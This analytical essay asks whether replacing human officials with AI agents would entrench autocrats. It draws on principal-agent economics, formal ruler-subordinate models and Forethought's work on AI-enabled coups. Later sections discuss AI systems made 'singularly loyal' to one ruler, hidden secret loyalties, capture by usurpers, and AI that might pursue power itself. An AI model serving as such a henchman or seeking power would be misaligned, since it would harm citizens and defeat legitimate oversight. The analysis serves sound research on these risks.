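# Replacing human officials with AI agents in autocracies

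## Why rulers depend on officials, and what replacing them with AI would mean

An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove its ruler or ruling party through free and fair elections. Autocrats govern through other people. Clerks process permits, inspectors visit factories and police officers make arrests, and their interests may differ from the ruler's. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now capable enough for governments to consider giving it some of this work. If AI could do most of the work, a ruler would have fewer officials to fear, watch and pay for loyalty. People who study autocracy and people who study AI disagree about whether that would make the ruler safer.

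Egorov and Sonin (2026) write in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of economic research on dictatorship, that "no dictator rules alone." Every ruler needs a ruling coalition, the people whose support keeps him in power. It includes generals, security chiefs, party leaders and sometimes the owners of large firms. These people are also the most likely to remove him. The survey cites political scientist Milan Svolik's estimate that 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002 fell to a coup. A much larger body of ordinary officials works beneath the coalition. Hardly any of them could overthrow a government, but they determine whether the ruler's orders have any effect outside the capital.

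### The inspector and the factory

A county inspector might have to check whether a factory keeps its smoke within the legal limit. If the factory leaves its filters off to save money, he can find this out when he visits. He may report it, or he may take a bribe and write that the factory complies. He may also look away without a bribe, because a proper inspection is tedious or because making trouble for the county's largest employer would hurt his career. In the capital, a false report would look the same as an honest report on a clean factory, whatever his reason for writing it.

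Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent to act on his behalf, but has difficulty getting the agent to do what he wants because he cannot fully observe what the agent does or knows. Moral hazard is the agent's temptation to act against the principal because such acts are hard to observe. The inspector also has discretion, the freedom to decide how, or whether, to apply a rule to a case. Some discretion is unavoidable because rules cannot cover every factory's circumstances, and it lets him sell favorable decisions.

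Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the fine for the factory is 50,000 yuan and the owner offers the inspector 10,000 not to report the violation. If the inspector has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, and being caught would cost him the equivalent of 100,000, then the expected cost of taking the bribe is 5,000 and he gains by accepting it. The government could deter him by raising the chance of being caught above one in ten, more than doubling the punishment, or paying him for each violation he reports. But the owner can raise his offer to nearly 50,000, so a reward that beats his best offer has to be close to the fine itself.

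Harsher punishment can even backfire. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) modeled a bribable inspector who monitors a factory's pollution, and showed that a higher penalty for corruption may cause pollution to rise. An inspector who expects bribes for hiding pollution has a reason to look for it, and he may look less hard if the penalty reduces his profit. Mookherjee and Png concluded that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it, though this is hard to do in practice.

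Inspectors usually answer to more than one boss. In China, county governments long paid the county's environmental inspectors and managed their careers, while county leaders' promotions depended heavily on economic growth. According to Zhu, Qiu and Liu's *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources*, this put inspectors under pressure to protect local firms, and some colluded with polluters. An inspector who ignored pollution might have been obeying the county while disobeying Beijing. A reform that began in 2016 put city-level bureaus in charge of these inspectors. Zhu, Qiu and Liu compared places that the reform reached at different times and found that it reduced air pollution, more likely by weakening county control than by adding money or staff.

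### What rulers fear from officials

A ruler's mildest worry is that officials will shirk, doing less than he asked or doing it only where someone is looking. China's central government installed monitoring stations along its major rivers and used the readings when deciding which local officials to promote. A station can only detect pollution from upstream. Research by He, Wang and Zhang found that local officials enforced the rules strictly on polluters just upstream of a station and neglected those downstream.

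Corruption includes the bribe in the example, and also inspectors extorting firms that have done nothing wrong. According to Justice Ministry figures reported in *China curbs excessive policing of enterprises* (Yang, 2026), the Chinese authorities have handled more than 66,000 tip-offs about abusive enforcement against businesses since March 2025 and helped firms recover 30.7 billion yuan. Such extortion harms a ruler politically as well as financially, because the firms blame the state for it.

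Refusal of orders is rarer and far more dangerous, because it tends to come when the ruler most needs obedience. He may not learn which orders his forces will refuse until he gives them. In December 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceausescu called a mass rally to display his support and met an angry crowd. Egorov and Sonin write that he had apparently also overestimated his support in the army and the security services.

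The last problem is plotting, in which officials use their positions to replace the ruler. This threat comes mainly from officials such as generals and chiefs of bodyguards, rather than inspectors. A technology could therefore end shirking in every county office without reducing the risk of a coup.

### The usual remedies and their costs

Good pay gives officials something to lose, but it is expensive across a whole civil service. Paying by results also invites abuse, since an inspector who earns from fines has a reason to report violations that don't exist. Xinhua's *China tightens oversight on administrative inspections of enterprises* (2025) reports that China's government issued a directive in January 2025 banning "profit-driven inspections", arbitrary seizures and unjustified orders to halt production.

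A ruler can also appoint inspectors to check the inspectors, but the new ones need checking too. China's air monitoring shows how much local officials can hide. Cities reported their own air quality until the central government automated the monitoring stations. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the reported figures just before and just after the switch at 654 stations. The switch did not change the air itself, so any jump in the figures measured how much pollution the cities had been hiding. Reported levels of PM10, inhalable particles such as dust and soot, rose by 35 percent and stayed higher.

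Local officials still had access to the equipment, and some sprayed water near the sensors. In 2016 the central government, which lacked the staff to run nearly 1,500 stations itself, handed them to six private firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then began giving other public contracts to whichever firm ran their stations. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. After a firm won a contract, its stations there reported cleaner air, but satellite measurements showed no change. By a rough calculation, collusion offset between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's gains in the cities concerned.

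The inference is open to challenge. Lin Yang (2026), in conference slides on the paper *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, pointed out that a satellite image with a resolution of ten kilometres could miss factories that moved a short way from a station, and that a city might hire its assigned firm simply because the firm was already there. On this reading, the reform still did some good, because cheating had been free and now cost a contract. There is little doubt that collusion happens. The slides also describe a 2018 case in the city of Linfen, where the authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the monitoring firm, for blocking air inlets, spraying sensors and similar tricks that cut the readings by 30 to 50 percent.

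Rotation, the practice of moving officials between posts every few years, gives them less time to befriend factory owners or find allies in a garrison. Egorov and Sonin cite research that credits job rotation and promotion within the Chinese Communist Party with helping it avoid a common problem in autocracies, where rulers pick loyal but mediocre subordinates because able ones are more dangerous. They also cite evidence that personal ties still count for much at the very top. But rotation loses local knowledge, because an official who leaves after three years takes with him what he has learned, such as which factories run their furnaces at night.

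Purges frighten the officials who remain. China's discipline authorities punished 983,000 people in 2025, up from 889,000 the year before, according to Cao (2026), in *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*. These totals are a better measure of the scale of the effort than of the amount of corruption, since a rise may reflect more wrongdoing or stricter enforcement. They may also reflect more than corruption. Semafor's *China ramps up push for party discipline* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal interpretation of the campaign as a demand by China's leader, Xi Jinping, for more commitment to his agenda. Purges also remove experienced people. By January 2026, only two of the original seven members of the commission that commands China's armed forces, Xi and one other, were still in good political standing, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics*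 (2026). The discipline bodies need policing too, and in 2025 they opened cases against 4,119 of their own cadres (officials of a ruling communist party or of the state it runs), according to Yang (2026), in *China’s disciplinary bodies penalize over 3,700 staff in 2025*.

Many rulers set agencies against each other, using a secret police to watch the army and perhaps a guard force to watch the secret police. The agencies duplicate work and hide information from their rivals. Egorov and Sonin note that a ruler who relies on secret services for information also, in effect, shares power and money with them.

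### Watching officials and doing without them

All these remedies leave the official in place. AI can serve the same purpose by monitoring human officials more closely. Replacement means that AI does their work without them. Much writing on technology and autocracy does not distinguish monitoring from replacement, but they affect a ruler's dependence on officials differently, because a constantly monitored inspector can still refuse to go to the factory.

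China's recent rules for factory visits use technology partly to monitor inspectors and partly to replace them. Inspectors must now show a code, which the firm scans to see who they are, what they have come to check and under which law, and the scan leaves a record. *规范执法行为 扫码入企护航民营经济发展* (Sun, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the scheme, quotes the head of a farm-supply company in Inner Mongolia who used to receive as many as five or six inspections in a day. The code is a form of monitoring and needs no AI. But according to CGTN (2025), a Justice Ministry spokesperson told reporters that the directive of January 2025 also tells agencies not to visit where shared data or "smart supervision" can settle the matter, so technology takes over part of the inspector's job.

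AI can replace officials to different degrees. In partial replacement, an AI system drafts a decision and a human signs it. In full replacement, the decision takes effect without a human signature. The difference matters because a person who signs can still take a bribe from a factory owner or refuse an order by declining to sign.

The official's job also matters. The Fujian provincial government's rules on enforcement staff, *福建省行政执法人员管理办法* (2026), took effect on 1 October 2026 and list licensing, penalties, compulsory measures, official certification, expropriation, inspection and the payment of benefits. These fall fairly naturally into administration (files, permits, benefits), inspection (finding violations) and enforcement (fines, seizures, arrests). The table gives hypothetical examples of what AI might do in each.

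| Work | Monitoring | Partial replacement | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Software flags clerks who sit on applications | AI drafts a permit and a clerk signs it | AI grants or refuses the permit |
| Inspection | AI compares an inspector's reports with sensor data | AI picks out a suspect factory and an inspector confirms the violation | AI records the violation from sensor data alone |
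| Enforcement | AI reviews video of a seizure | AI drafts a fine and an official approves it | AI imposes the fine and debits the firm's account |

Arrests fit the last column badly. Software can order one, but someone, or some machine, has to go to the door.

### AI agents, and two predictions

The systems that could do such work are called AI agents, though "agent" has a different meaning here than in economics. They use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. *Governing AI Agents*, a law article (Kolt 2025), describes the usual design, in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) breaks a goal into smaller tasks, keeps notes in an external memory and uses other software to act. While a chatbot might explain the pollution rules to an inspector, an agent could pull a factory's electricity records, compare them with its emissions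 reports, write up the violation and file the penalty notice.

Whether it would do so faithfully depends on its alignment, the degree to which an AI system reliably does what those in charge of it intend. A system aligned in this sense is not necessarily good or just, since a perfectly aligned enforcement agent would carry out a cruel ruler's orders.

The entrenchment claim is that AI agents would free rulers from much of their dependence on people who can shirk, steal, refuse or plot, making autocracies harder to reform or overthrow. The rival claim is that rulers would still depend on agents whose conduct they could not fully observe, but these would be AI systems of uncertain alignment and the vendors that build, supply or run them for the government.

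## Formal models of a ruler and a subordinate

Economists and political scientists have modeled the relationship between a ruler and a subordinate as a game to try to work out what makes the subordinate dangerous. They state what each player knows, can do and stands to gain, then calculate how each would behave if he looked after his own interests. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a co-author of one early game of this kind called it a "toy model" and compared it to the model of the atom in high school physics, which gives a rough idea of how things work but is little use for precise estimates.

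The subordinate in these games is human, and the games rest on assumptions about what he wants, what it would take to buy him, how able he is and where else he could go. Some of those assumptions fail if the subordinate is a machine, and changing them shows which of the ruler's worries would remain.

### The vizier and the bribe

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) models a game among a dictator, his vizier (a chief minister or adviser) and an outside enemy who wants to overthrow the dictator. The dictator cannot tell how dangerous the enemy is, so he employs the vizier to judge this, and an abler vizier judges it more accurately. But the enemy can promise the vizier a reward for treason, and an abler vizier is also better at judging when to accept. Gehlbach writes in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* that this was the first model of the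 loyalty-competence trade-off, the problem that leads many autocrats to appoint loyal mediocrities.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) gives a slightly different version of the game, with a "lieutenant" in place of the vizier. In each period the ruler is in danger with probability q. The lieutenant's competence, θ, is the probability that he reads the situation correctly, and it ranges from one half (no better than a coin toss) to one (certainty). If he reports danger, the ruler adopts a costly policy that guarantees the ruler stays in power. If he reports no danger, the ruler saves the money but loses power if the lieutenant was wrong.

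A lieutenant who sees no danger has no reason to lie. One who does see danger has a choice. If he tells the truth, the ruler survives and pays him a wage, w. If he lies and the danger is real, the ruler falls and the victorious enemy pays him a reward, R. If he lies and has misread the situation, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and imposes a punishment, π. He therefore betrays the ruler if

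R > w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

The last fraction is the odds that the ruler is safe when the lieutenant believes the ruler is in danger. This fraction is smaller for a more able lieutenant, who therefore needs a smaller reward to betray the ruler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ruler is in danger in one period out of five, the wage is 10 and the punishment is equivalent to losing 100.

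| Lieutenant's accuracy | Chance that the danger he sees is real | Reward above which he betrays |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 303 |
| 90% | 69% | 59 |
| 99% | 96% | 14 |
| 100% | 100% | 10 |

In the last row, the lieutenant is certain that the ruler will fall and be unable to punish him, so only his wage keeps him loyal. Doubling the punishment to 200 would raise the lieutenant's price from 303 to 570 if he put the chance of the ruler's fall at 60 percent, but only from about 14 to about 18 if he put it at 99 percent. Promised rewards have a weakness too, as Egorov and Sonin pointed out in 2011, because the ruler may not keep his word once the danger has passed.

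The ruler does not know what the enemy has offered the lieutenant, so he has to decide in advance how competent a lieutenant to choose. A less competent lieutenant sometimes misses a real threat and raises false alarms that lead to needless precautions, while a more competent one makes fewer mistakes but may betray the ruler. Egorov and Sonin prove that the ruler chooses a less competent lieutenant when he has more to lose from being overthrown, and a more competent one when precautions are expensive.

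Egorov and Sonin's 2026 paper extends the game to many periods. A ruler who kills his defeated opponents faces fewer challengers, but his reputation for killing gives whoever overthrows him a stronger reason to kill him. With more to lose, he appoints less competent advisers and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin call the result a "degenerate autocracy" and offer Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example. They note that Vladimir Putin had promoted as many as seven former bodyguards to senior government posts, and argue that his circle gave him bad advice rather than betraying him. The case fits their theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that long-serving rulers gather power until nobody can stop a bad decision. They regard the two explanations as complementary.

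The enemy has no obvious way to reward an AI adviser for treason. If no reward works, a more accurate system is no less loyal than a crude one, so the trade-off between loyalty and competence would disappear. The ruler would have no reason to appoint a mediocre adviser and would pick the most accurate system he could get. With the numbers above and 99 percent accuracy, he would fall only when the system missed a real danger, about once in 500 periods.

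That conclusion also requires that nobody else can alter the system's reports. Suppose an engineer sees the warnings before the ruler does and can suppress them. A more accurate system makes him more dangerous, because he can rely on its judgment and doesn't need to be a gifted judge of politics himself. If the system is 99 percent accurate, so is he, and a reward of just over 14 is enough to bribe him.

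### Two ways for a security agency to cheat

A secret police can misuse its budget as well as its information. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) modeled a ruler and the security agency that stops his opponents from organizing. They distinguished two kinds of moral hazard. In "politics", the agent uses his position to take a larger share of the regime's spoils at the ruler's expense. In "corruption", he enriches himself without reducing the ruler's spoils, for example when a police chief extorts shopkeepers. Dragu and Przeworski concluded that a ruler prefers agents who take from him to agents who steal from other people.

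The ruler in their model starts with resources of 1. He gives the agency a budget, B, and promises its head, the agent, a share, s, of the remaining 1 − B. The agent spends part of the budget on protecting the regime and diverts the rest. The amount he spends on protection equals the probability that the regime survives, and if it falls, neither gets anything. Each unit he diverts to politics adds to his share of the spoils, while each unit he diverts to corruption earns him a fixed return, γ, between 0 and 1.

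Dragu and Przeworski solve the game in the article's appendix. If the agent is tempted only by politics, the ruler's best choice is to spend a third of his resources on security and promise the agent a third of what is left. The regime then survives with probability 1/3, and the expected payoffs are 4/27 (about 0.148) for the ruler and 2/27 (about 0.074) for the agent. The possibility of corruption makes no difference when γ is below 2/3, but above that it leaves both worse off. When γ is at its maximum of 1, the share spent on security and the chance of survival both fall to 1/4, the ruler's payoff falls to 0.125, and the agent's falls to about 0.063.

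The agent diverts nothing in either case, because the ruler sets the budget and the promised share so that the agent would not gain by diverting money. A larger budget gives the agent more to steal. When the temptation is political, this effect is partly offset because money spent on security leaves smaller spoils to fight over. The return on corruption does not shrink in this way. With γ at 1, keeping the agent honest with a budget of a third would require promising him half the remaining spoils, up from a third. The ruler prefers to cut the budget, so the harm comes from a greater risk of losing power.

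The fractions, such as the one-in-three chance of survival, follow from how Dragu and Przeworski set up the game and are not estimates for real dictators. Even the direction of some results depends on the setup. In *Preventive Repression*, corruption weakens the regime's protection and leads the ruler to spend less on security. In *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski 2024), security spending rises while repressive capacity falls as corruption and similar problems grow. A fall in security spending after a government automated its police would therefore be weak evidence of how strong the police had become.

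If a machine did the agent's work and wanted nothing for itself, the ruler could set the promised share at zero without risking theft. Dragu and Przeworski did not make this change to their model. With it, the ruler would maximize B × (1 − B) by spending half his resources on security. His chance of survival would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and his payoff from 0.148 to 0.25.

A machine would probably do the job less well than an honest human agent. Suppose that each unit of spending on the machine buys a fraction, e, of the protection that the same spending on an honest human would buy. The ruler's payoff is then e/4 and his chance of survival is e/2. He gains from switching if e is above 16/27, or about 0.59, but he becomes safer only if e is above 2/3. Between those values he would choose the machine even though it made him more likely to fall, because he would no longer share the spoils. A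 ruler's decision to automate is therefore weak evidence that automation makes his hold on power more secure.

If a firm builds and runs the machine, the security budget goes to the firm, which can divert money by padding its invoices or neglecting maintenance. The firm would then take the agent's place in the model, and the ruler would again have to choose between a small budget and an expensive promise.

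### The subordinate who could become the ruler

The vizier in Egorov and Sonin's game can help an enemy take power but cannot take it himself. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) drop that restriction in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, which borrows from the economics of organizations. A supervisor often gets effort from a subordinate through a relational contract, a bargain that no court enforces and that lasts because each side would lose by breaking it. Theories of such contracts usually assume the boss's identity is fixed. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo argue that this is a mistake in a dictatorship, where the subordinate may seize the boss's position.

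A coup may also be the subordinate's only alternative to continuing to serve. A company's employee can resign, but a dictator may treat a resignation as betrayal and respond with prison or death. In the theory, the subordinate can therefore also use the threat of a coup to punish a ruler who breaks his promises. If the coup succeeds, the subordinate becomes the ruler and faces the same problem with a subordinate of his own.

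According to the project's later abstract, in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), competent agents produce more wealth for the ruler but are also more likely to succeed in a coup. They also have more reason to attempt one, because they would be better at preventing coups once in power. A ruler who governs through an agent therefore picks one who is neither too competent nor too incompetent. Competent rulers are willing to recruit more competent agents, while incompetent rulers whose office is lucrative in itself are more likely to rule alone.

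Gehlbach gives a historical example of each pattern. Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years, had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defense minister. Joseph Stalin relied on Vyacheslav Molotov, who was capable but less so than Trotsky. Kemal Atatürk, whom Gehlbach considers supremely competent, was comfortable relying for most of his time in power on İsmet İnönü, an able diplomat and strategist who succeeded him as president of Turkey. These examples illustrate the theory but do not test it, since Gehlbach and his colleagues chose them to fit.

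For AI agents, the most important assumption in this theory is that the subordinate wants power. If an AI system had no drive to rule, it could be as competent as the ruler liked, and he would have no reason to settle for a less able subordinate like Molotov. Rulers like Amin would gain the most, because they now avoid able subordinates for fear of being overthrown. But if AI systems did pursue power, then under the same theory the most able system would have the most to gain from a coup.

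Removing the threat of a coup would also remove what holds the ruler to his promises. This would matter to the generals and ministers who remain, though not to machines, which need no promises. If the ruler can run the state without these officials, and they can no longer bring it to a halt, he has less reason to give them what he promised. They might foresee this and move against him while they still could, which would make the period of replacement more dangerous for him than the periods before or after. None of the three models covers this period, because the kind of subordinate is fixed in each.

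A subordinate's prospects elsewhere affect his loyalty even if he has no wish to rule. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models subordinates who each choose how loyal to be, and their choices determine the dictator's chance of survival. The trade-off between loyalty and competence arises from what subordinates could expect if they no longer served the dictator. An AI system has no career to protect and would work equally well for a successor who gained control of it. This removes one temptation to defect but also a source of loyalty, since a bodyguard who expects to be executed with his ruler will fight hard to save him.

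### What a model can establish

A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and it can expose assumptions that an informal argument leaves out. For example, writing down the vizier's choice shows that the argument that rulers will be safer because nobody can bribe a machine leaves out who else sees the warning. Models also help identify which quantities matter, since few people would guess that a harsher punishment does almost nothing to deter a well-informed traitor.

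These models cannot predict the size of an effect, because nobody has measured the chance of danger, the reward for treason or the return on corruption in a real dictatorship. Egorov and Sonin list several studies that have confirmed the trade-off between loyalty and competence in different settings, so its direction has some support among human officials, but there is no comparable evidence on AI agents.

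The results also depend on which actors the model includes. In *Authoritarian Institutions*, Egorov and Sonin (2024) warn that a game between a dictator and a subordinate represents a dictatorship no better than a game between a principal and an agent represents a large firm. They describe such games as "merely instruments" for studying institutions, organizations and networks. In their 2026 paper, they add that modeling only a few actors leaves all the others with no power to act. In a two-player game between a ruler and a human vizier, the actors left out are mostly other courtiers and the public, but if an AI replaced the vizier, the game would also leave out the engineers who maintain the system and the firm that supplies it.

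A model's conclusion can also depend on the options it gives the ruler. Egorov and Sonin mention a model by McMahon and Slantchev in which the ruler appoints the most competent general available but gives him too few resources to succeed in a coup. All these models assume that a ruler obtains loyalty with money or fear. An official who sincerely believes in the regime needs less of both, so replacing him with an AI agent would gain the ruler less than the models suggest.

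### What it costs to keep an official honest

These models concern people close to the ruler, but the same logic applies to a county inspector. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from none of the papers above. Suppose the inspector earns w, could earn u in another job and would gain g by cheating. The government detects cheating with probability p, and the ruler lasts long enough to punish it with probability s. An inspector who is punished loses his post and falls back on u, so the expected cost of cheating is p × s × (w − u). He complies if this is at least as large as g, which means that his pay must be at least

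w = u + g / (p × s)

Let u be 10, g be 2, p be 0.1 and s be 0.8. The inspector's pay must then be 35, more than three times what he could earn elsewhere, to deter him from taking a gain of only 2. If closer monitoring raises the chance of detection to 0.5, the pay needed falls to 15, so the closer monitoring would be worth up to 20 per inspector.

As in the vizier's calculation, the result depends on the ruler's chance of survival. If that chance falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the pay needed to keep an official honest rises from 35 to 60 without extra monitoring, and from 15 to 20 with it. The ruler therefore has to pay the most for honest officials when he is weakest and probably least able to afford them.

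An AI agent that has no use for a bribe removes g, and it needs no salary. In their place come a running cost, c, and an expected loss, L, from malfunction or from capture, meaning that somebody other than the ruler gains control of the system. If both would do the same work equally well, the ruler gains by switching when

c + L < u + g / (p × s) + m

where m is the cost of monitoring the human. Suppose the AI agent costs 5 to run. It has a 2 percent chance of a malfunction that would cost the ruler 400, which adds 8, and a 0.1 percent chance of a capture that would cost him 10,000, which adds 10. The total is 23. This is cheaper than the poorly monitored inspector at 35, but if close monitoring costs 3, the well-monitored inspector is cheaper still at 18. Better monitoring therefore competes with replacement, and a government that has already installed cameras and sensors may have less reason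 to dismiss its inspectors.

The choice depends heavily on the probability of capture, the rarest event. If that probability were 0.3 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the expected loss from using the AI agent would be 43, higher than with either inspector. A ruler could hardly learn from experience which probability was correct. The calculation also treats each inspector's replacement separately, although copies of one model may all fail together.

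A weak ruler has more reason to switch to the AI agent. At a survival chance of 0.4, the well-monitored inspector and the AI agent both cost 23, and at any lower chance the AI agent costs less. This holds only if the risk of capture stays the same as the ruler weakens, which is doubtful because his enemies have the most reason to seize the system when he is close to falling.

The AI agent could affect the bargain between ruler and official even if the ruler never used it. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, by Padró i Miquel and Yared, models a government that leaves the prevention of riots, crime or tax evasion to an agent who is better placed to do it. The government can intervene by force, but this harms both sides. AI could reduce the harm to the government. An official who knew this would be less able to demand a higher salary for work that only he could do.

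A ruler can also pay the inspector 10 and let him cheat. If the bribes harm the ruler by less than 8, this is cheaper than the monitored inspector or the machine. A ruler who cares little about factory smoke may readily choose this, especially if the salary also buys political support, as selectorate theory (which explains a ruler's survival by how he rewards his supporters) would suggest. Such a ruler would first consider replacing officials whose cheating threatens his revenue or safety.

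## The argument that AI officials would entrench a ruler

In the formal models, a ruler pays or frightens his subordinates because they could harm him. Writers on AI and political power worry more about the people he rules. An official who can harm a ruler can also restrain him, and citizens would lose that protection if a machine took the official's place. The argument runs as follows:

1. A ruler's orders have little effect unless many people cooperate.
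2. Those people can refuse, delay, leak or defect, and a ruler who expects this will avoid giving some orders.
3. AI systems could do their work, and whoever builds or commissions the systems could make them loyal to one person.
4. A ruler who replaced his officials with such systems would therefore escape a check on his power.

Officials can provide this check without being brave or good. A clerk who loses a dissident's file protects him just as well if the reason is laziness rather than principle.

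### A workforce loyal to one person

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The paper is mainly about how a small group could seize power, in a democracy or an autocracy, but much of it also applies to a ruler trying to keep power. They observe that even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and a wider workforce, and that this dependence spreads power through society. He would not have to earn the allegiance of an AI workforce, which could be "singularly loyal", meaning that it would obey one person or a small group whatever happened.

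Proponents of this argument consider the danger greatest in armies, where robots could replace soldiers. In civil government, loyal AI systems could carry out surveillance and censorship, and pursue the ruler's opponents. Strikes and civil disobedience might stop working, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could also replace the supporters who helped him take power, and might then stay in office indefinitely.

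All this assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields like public administration, planning and persuasion, and that can also control robots. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say this is far beyond the AI of 2025. They calculate that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030, but only if each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. If that estimate were badly wrong, the argument about loyalty would still matter, though later and perhaps for fewer jobs.

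Forethought expects competition to push AI companies and armies to automate. For the rest of government, it cites other motives, namely better services, greater efficiency and leaders' desire for more loyal staff. An army that automates slowly may lose a war, but an autocracy's civil administration doesn't face that kind of competition. A ruler who distrusts the new systems can therefore keep human inspectors in a county permit office for another ten years without risking military defeat.

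The systems would also not be loyal to a leader by default. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect pressure to make government AI follow the law and ethical norms as well as instructions. They doubt that this pressure will always succeed, partly because leaders have the motive and authority to insist on loyalty, and partly because it is hard to specify how an AI system should behave. In one of their scenarios, a popular president orders agencies to adopt AI that puts his directives first and only minimally checks whether they are legal. Some officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let the plan go ahead.

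An autocrat would meet less resistance than that president, since his newspapers and courts are already less independent. But he would face the same technical difficulty, because his engineers might fail to make the systems loyal to him, or might give them secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve someone else).

O'Keefe et al. (2025), in the *Fordham Law Review*, defend a possible safeguard called law-following AI, which they contrast with "AI henchmen", agents loyal enough to break the law for whoever they serve. Law-following AI could stop a president who exceeds his powers, because it would refuse his illegal orders. It would do less to stop an autocrat who makes the law himself. If he decrees that petitioning the government is a crime, a law-following agent will help punish the petitioners.

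AI officials would make it harder for citizens to bring down a regime, but they might not make it any harder for a security chief to take it over from the ruler. Most of the authoritarian rulers in Svolik's count fell to coups, which usually come from inside the regime. Human officials may hesitate to obey a usurper, which gives the deposed ruler some time to regain power. AI agents would work equally well for a successor, so a usurper would have a functioning administration from his first day.

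### One leader's judgment in every office

The most detailed account of how AI could centralize an administration concerns the United States. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture based on research with fellow law professor Nicholas Bednar, Rozenshtein (2025) describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. Three are broader emergency powers, a flood of government messaging, and national security systems too secret for outsiders to inspect. The other two, central control of agencies and enforcement without discretion, directly concern the work of officials.

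Rozenshtein, an academic, learned how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern while working as a junior policy lawyer at the Justice Department. He says civil servants have a great deal of autonomy, mainly because no president can in practice direct millions of employees. AI could change this by acting as a "cognitive proxy" that applies the president's judgment and preferences to decisions throughout the executive branch.

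An instruction to the factory inspector to go easy on large employers but be strict with polluters near the capital now passes through a ministry, a province and a county before it reaches him. Officials at each level interpret it, and some weaken it. If a cognitive proxy replaced the inspector, the ruler's office could write the policy once, and copies of the same system would apply it in every county the same day. The office could also change the policy overnight, without retraining anybody or persuading a reluctant county leader.

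No government has enough staff to punish every violation, so officials have to choose which ones to pursue. Rozenshtein notes that American courts usually decline to review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule, because agencies have to ration scarce resources. If AI could detect every violation and start a case against each offender, officials could no longer cite limited resources as a reason for mercy. He imagines a single system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and issues an enforcement action against each of them. A president might even argue that the Constitution requires such complete enforcement, since it obliges the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed."

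Automated enforcement could also make existing laws harsher. Legislators often set high penalties because they expect officials to ignore minor cases. If inspectors catch one smoke violation in twenty and the fine is 50,000 yuan, each violation costs a factory 2,500 yuan on average. If sensors caught every violation, the average cost would rise to 50,000 yuan, twenty times as much.

The legal half of Rozenshtein's argument barely applies to an autocrat, who seldom needs a court's permission. The administrative half applies to him at least as well, but he may not want every rule enforced. A ruler can keep businessmen obedient by leaving most of them slightly in violation of something and prosecuting only those who cause trouble. He would lose friends if a system fined his cousin's factory along with all the others. He could have exceptions written into the software, but an engineer could then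 leak the list of them.

Rozenshtein argues that today's tools, or those of the next few years, could do everything he describes. His best example of AI reducing labor is Project Maven, an American military program that uses AI to analyze video and lets 20 people do work that used to take 2,000. But needing fewer analysts does not necessarily mean the military needs fewer people to act on what they find. His visa example also keeps human officers, who "blindly execute" the system's orders, so it depends on obedience that a ruler cannot count on.

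### Too much state or too little

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider it possible that AI could weaken a state instead of strengthening it. They start from the "narrow corridor", an idea of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Liberty survives, on this account, where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to control the state. If the state becomes too strong, the country falls under a "despotic Leviathan", and if the state becomes too weak, it is left with an "absent Leviathan". (Leviathan was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state.)

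Bullock and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. It could give the state much greater powers of surveillance and control, or make private groups so capable that the state loses its legitimacy. They examine three ways this might happen. AI could take over discretionary decisions inside agencies. Bureaucracies could turn into single systems whose designers settle in advance what caseworkers used to decide. And AI could change how citizens in a democracy tell the government what they want.

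Replacing officials with AI agents would also affect citizens. A farmer who cannot pay a tax on time may be able to talk the local clerk into giving him another month. If software made the decision, he would have to persuade its designer, who probably works in the capital and whose name he is unlikely to know.

An autocracy is already on the despotic side of the corridor, so AI's effect there depends on whether citizens gain as much from it as the ruler does. In *will ai create permanent dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts told Truex that many people had expected social media to be good for democracy, but both organizers and governments used it. She expects AI to be similar. The comparison may be too hopeful about replacing officials, because social media could help a crowd gather or help the police find it, but it could not run a tax office after the staff had walked out,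 as AI agents might.

### Whether refusals have mattered

The argument depends on officials' refusals having some effect, as they sometimes have. In September 1972 John Dean, President Richard Nixon's counsel, gave the head of the American tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents whom the White House wanted investigated. Walters took it to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in a safe. This happened in a democracy, where Walters risked his job but not his life.

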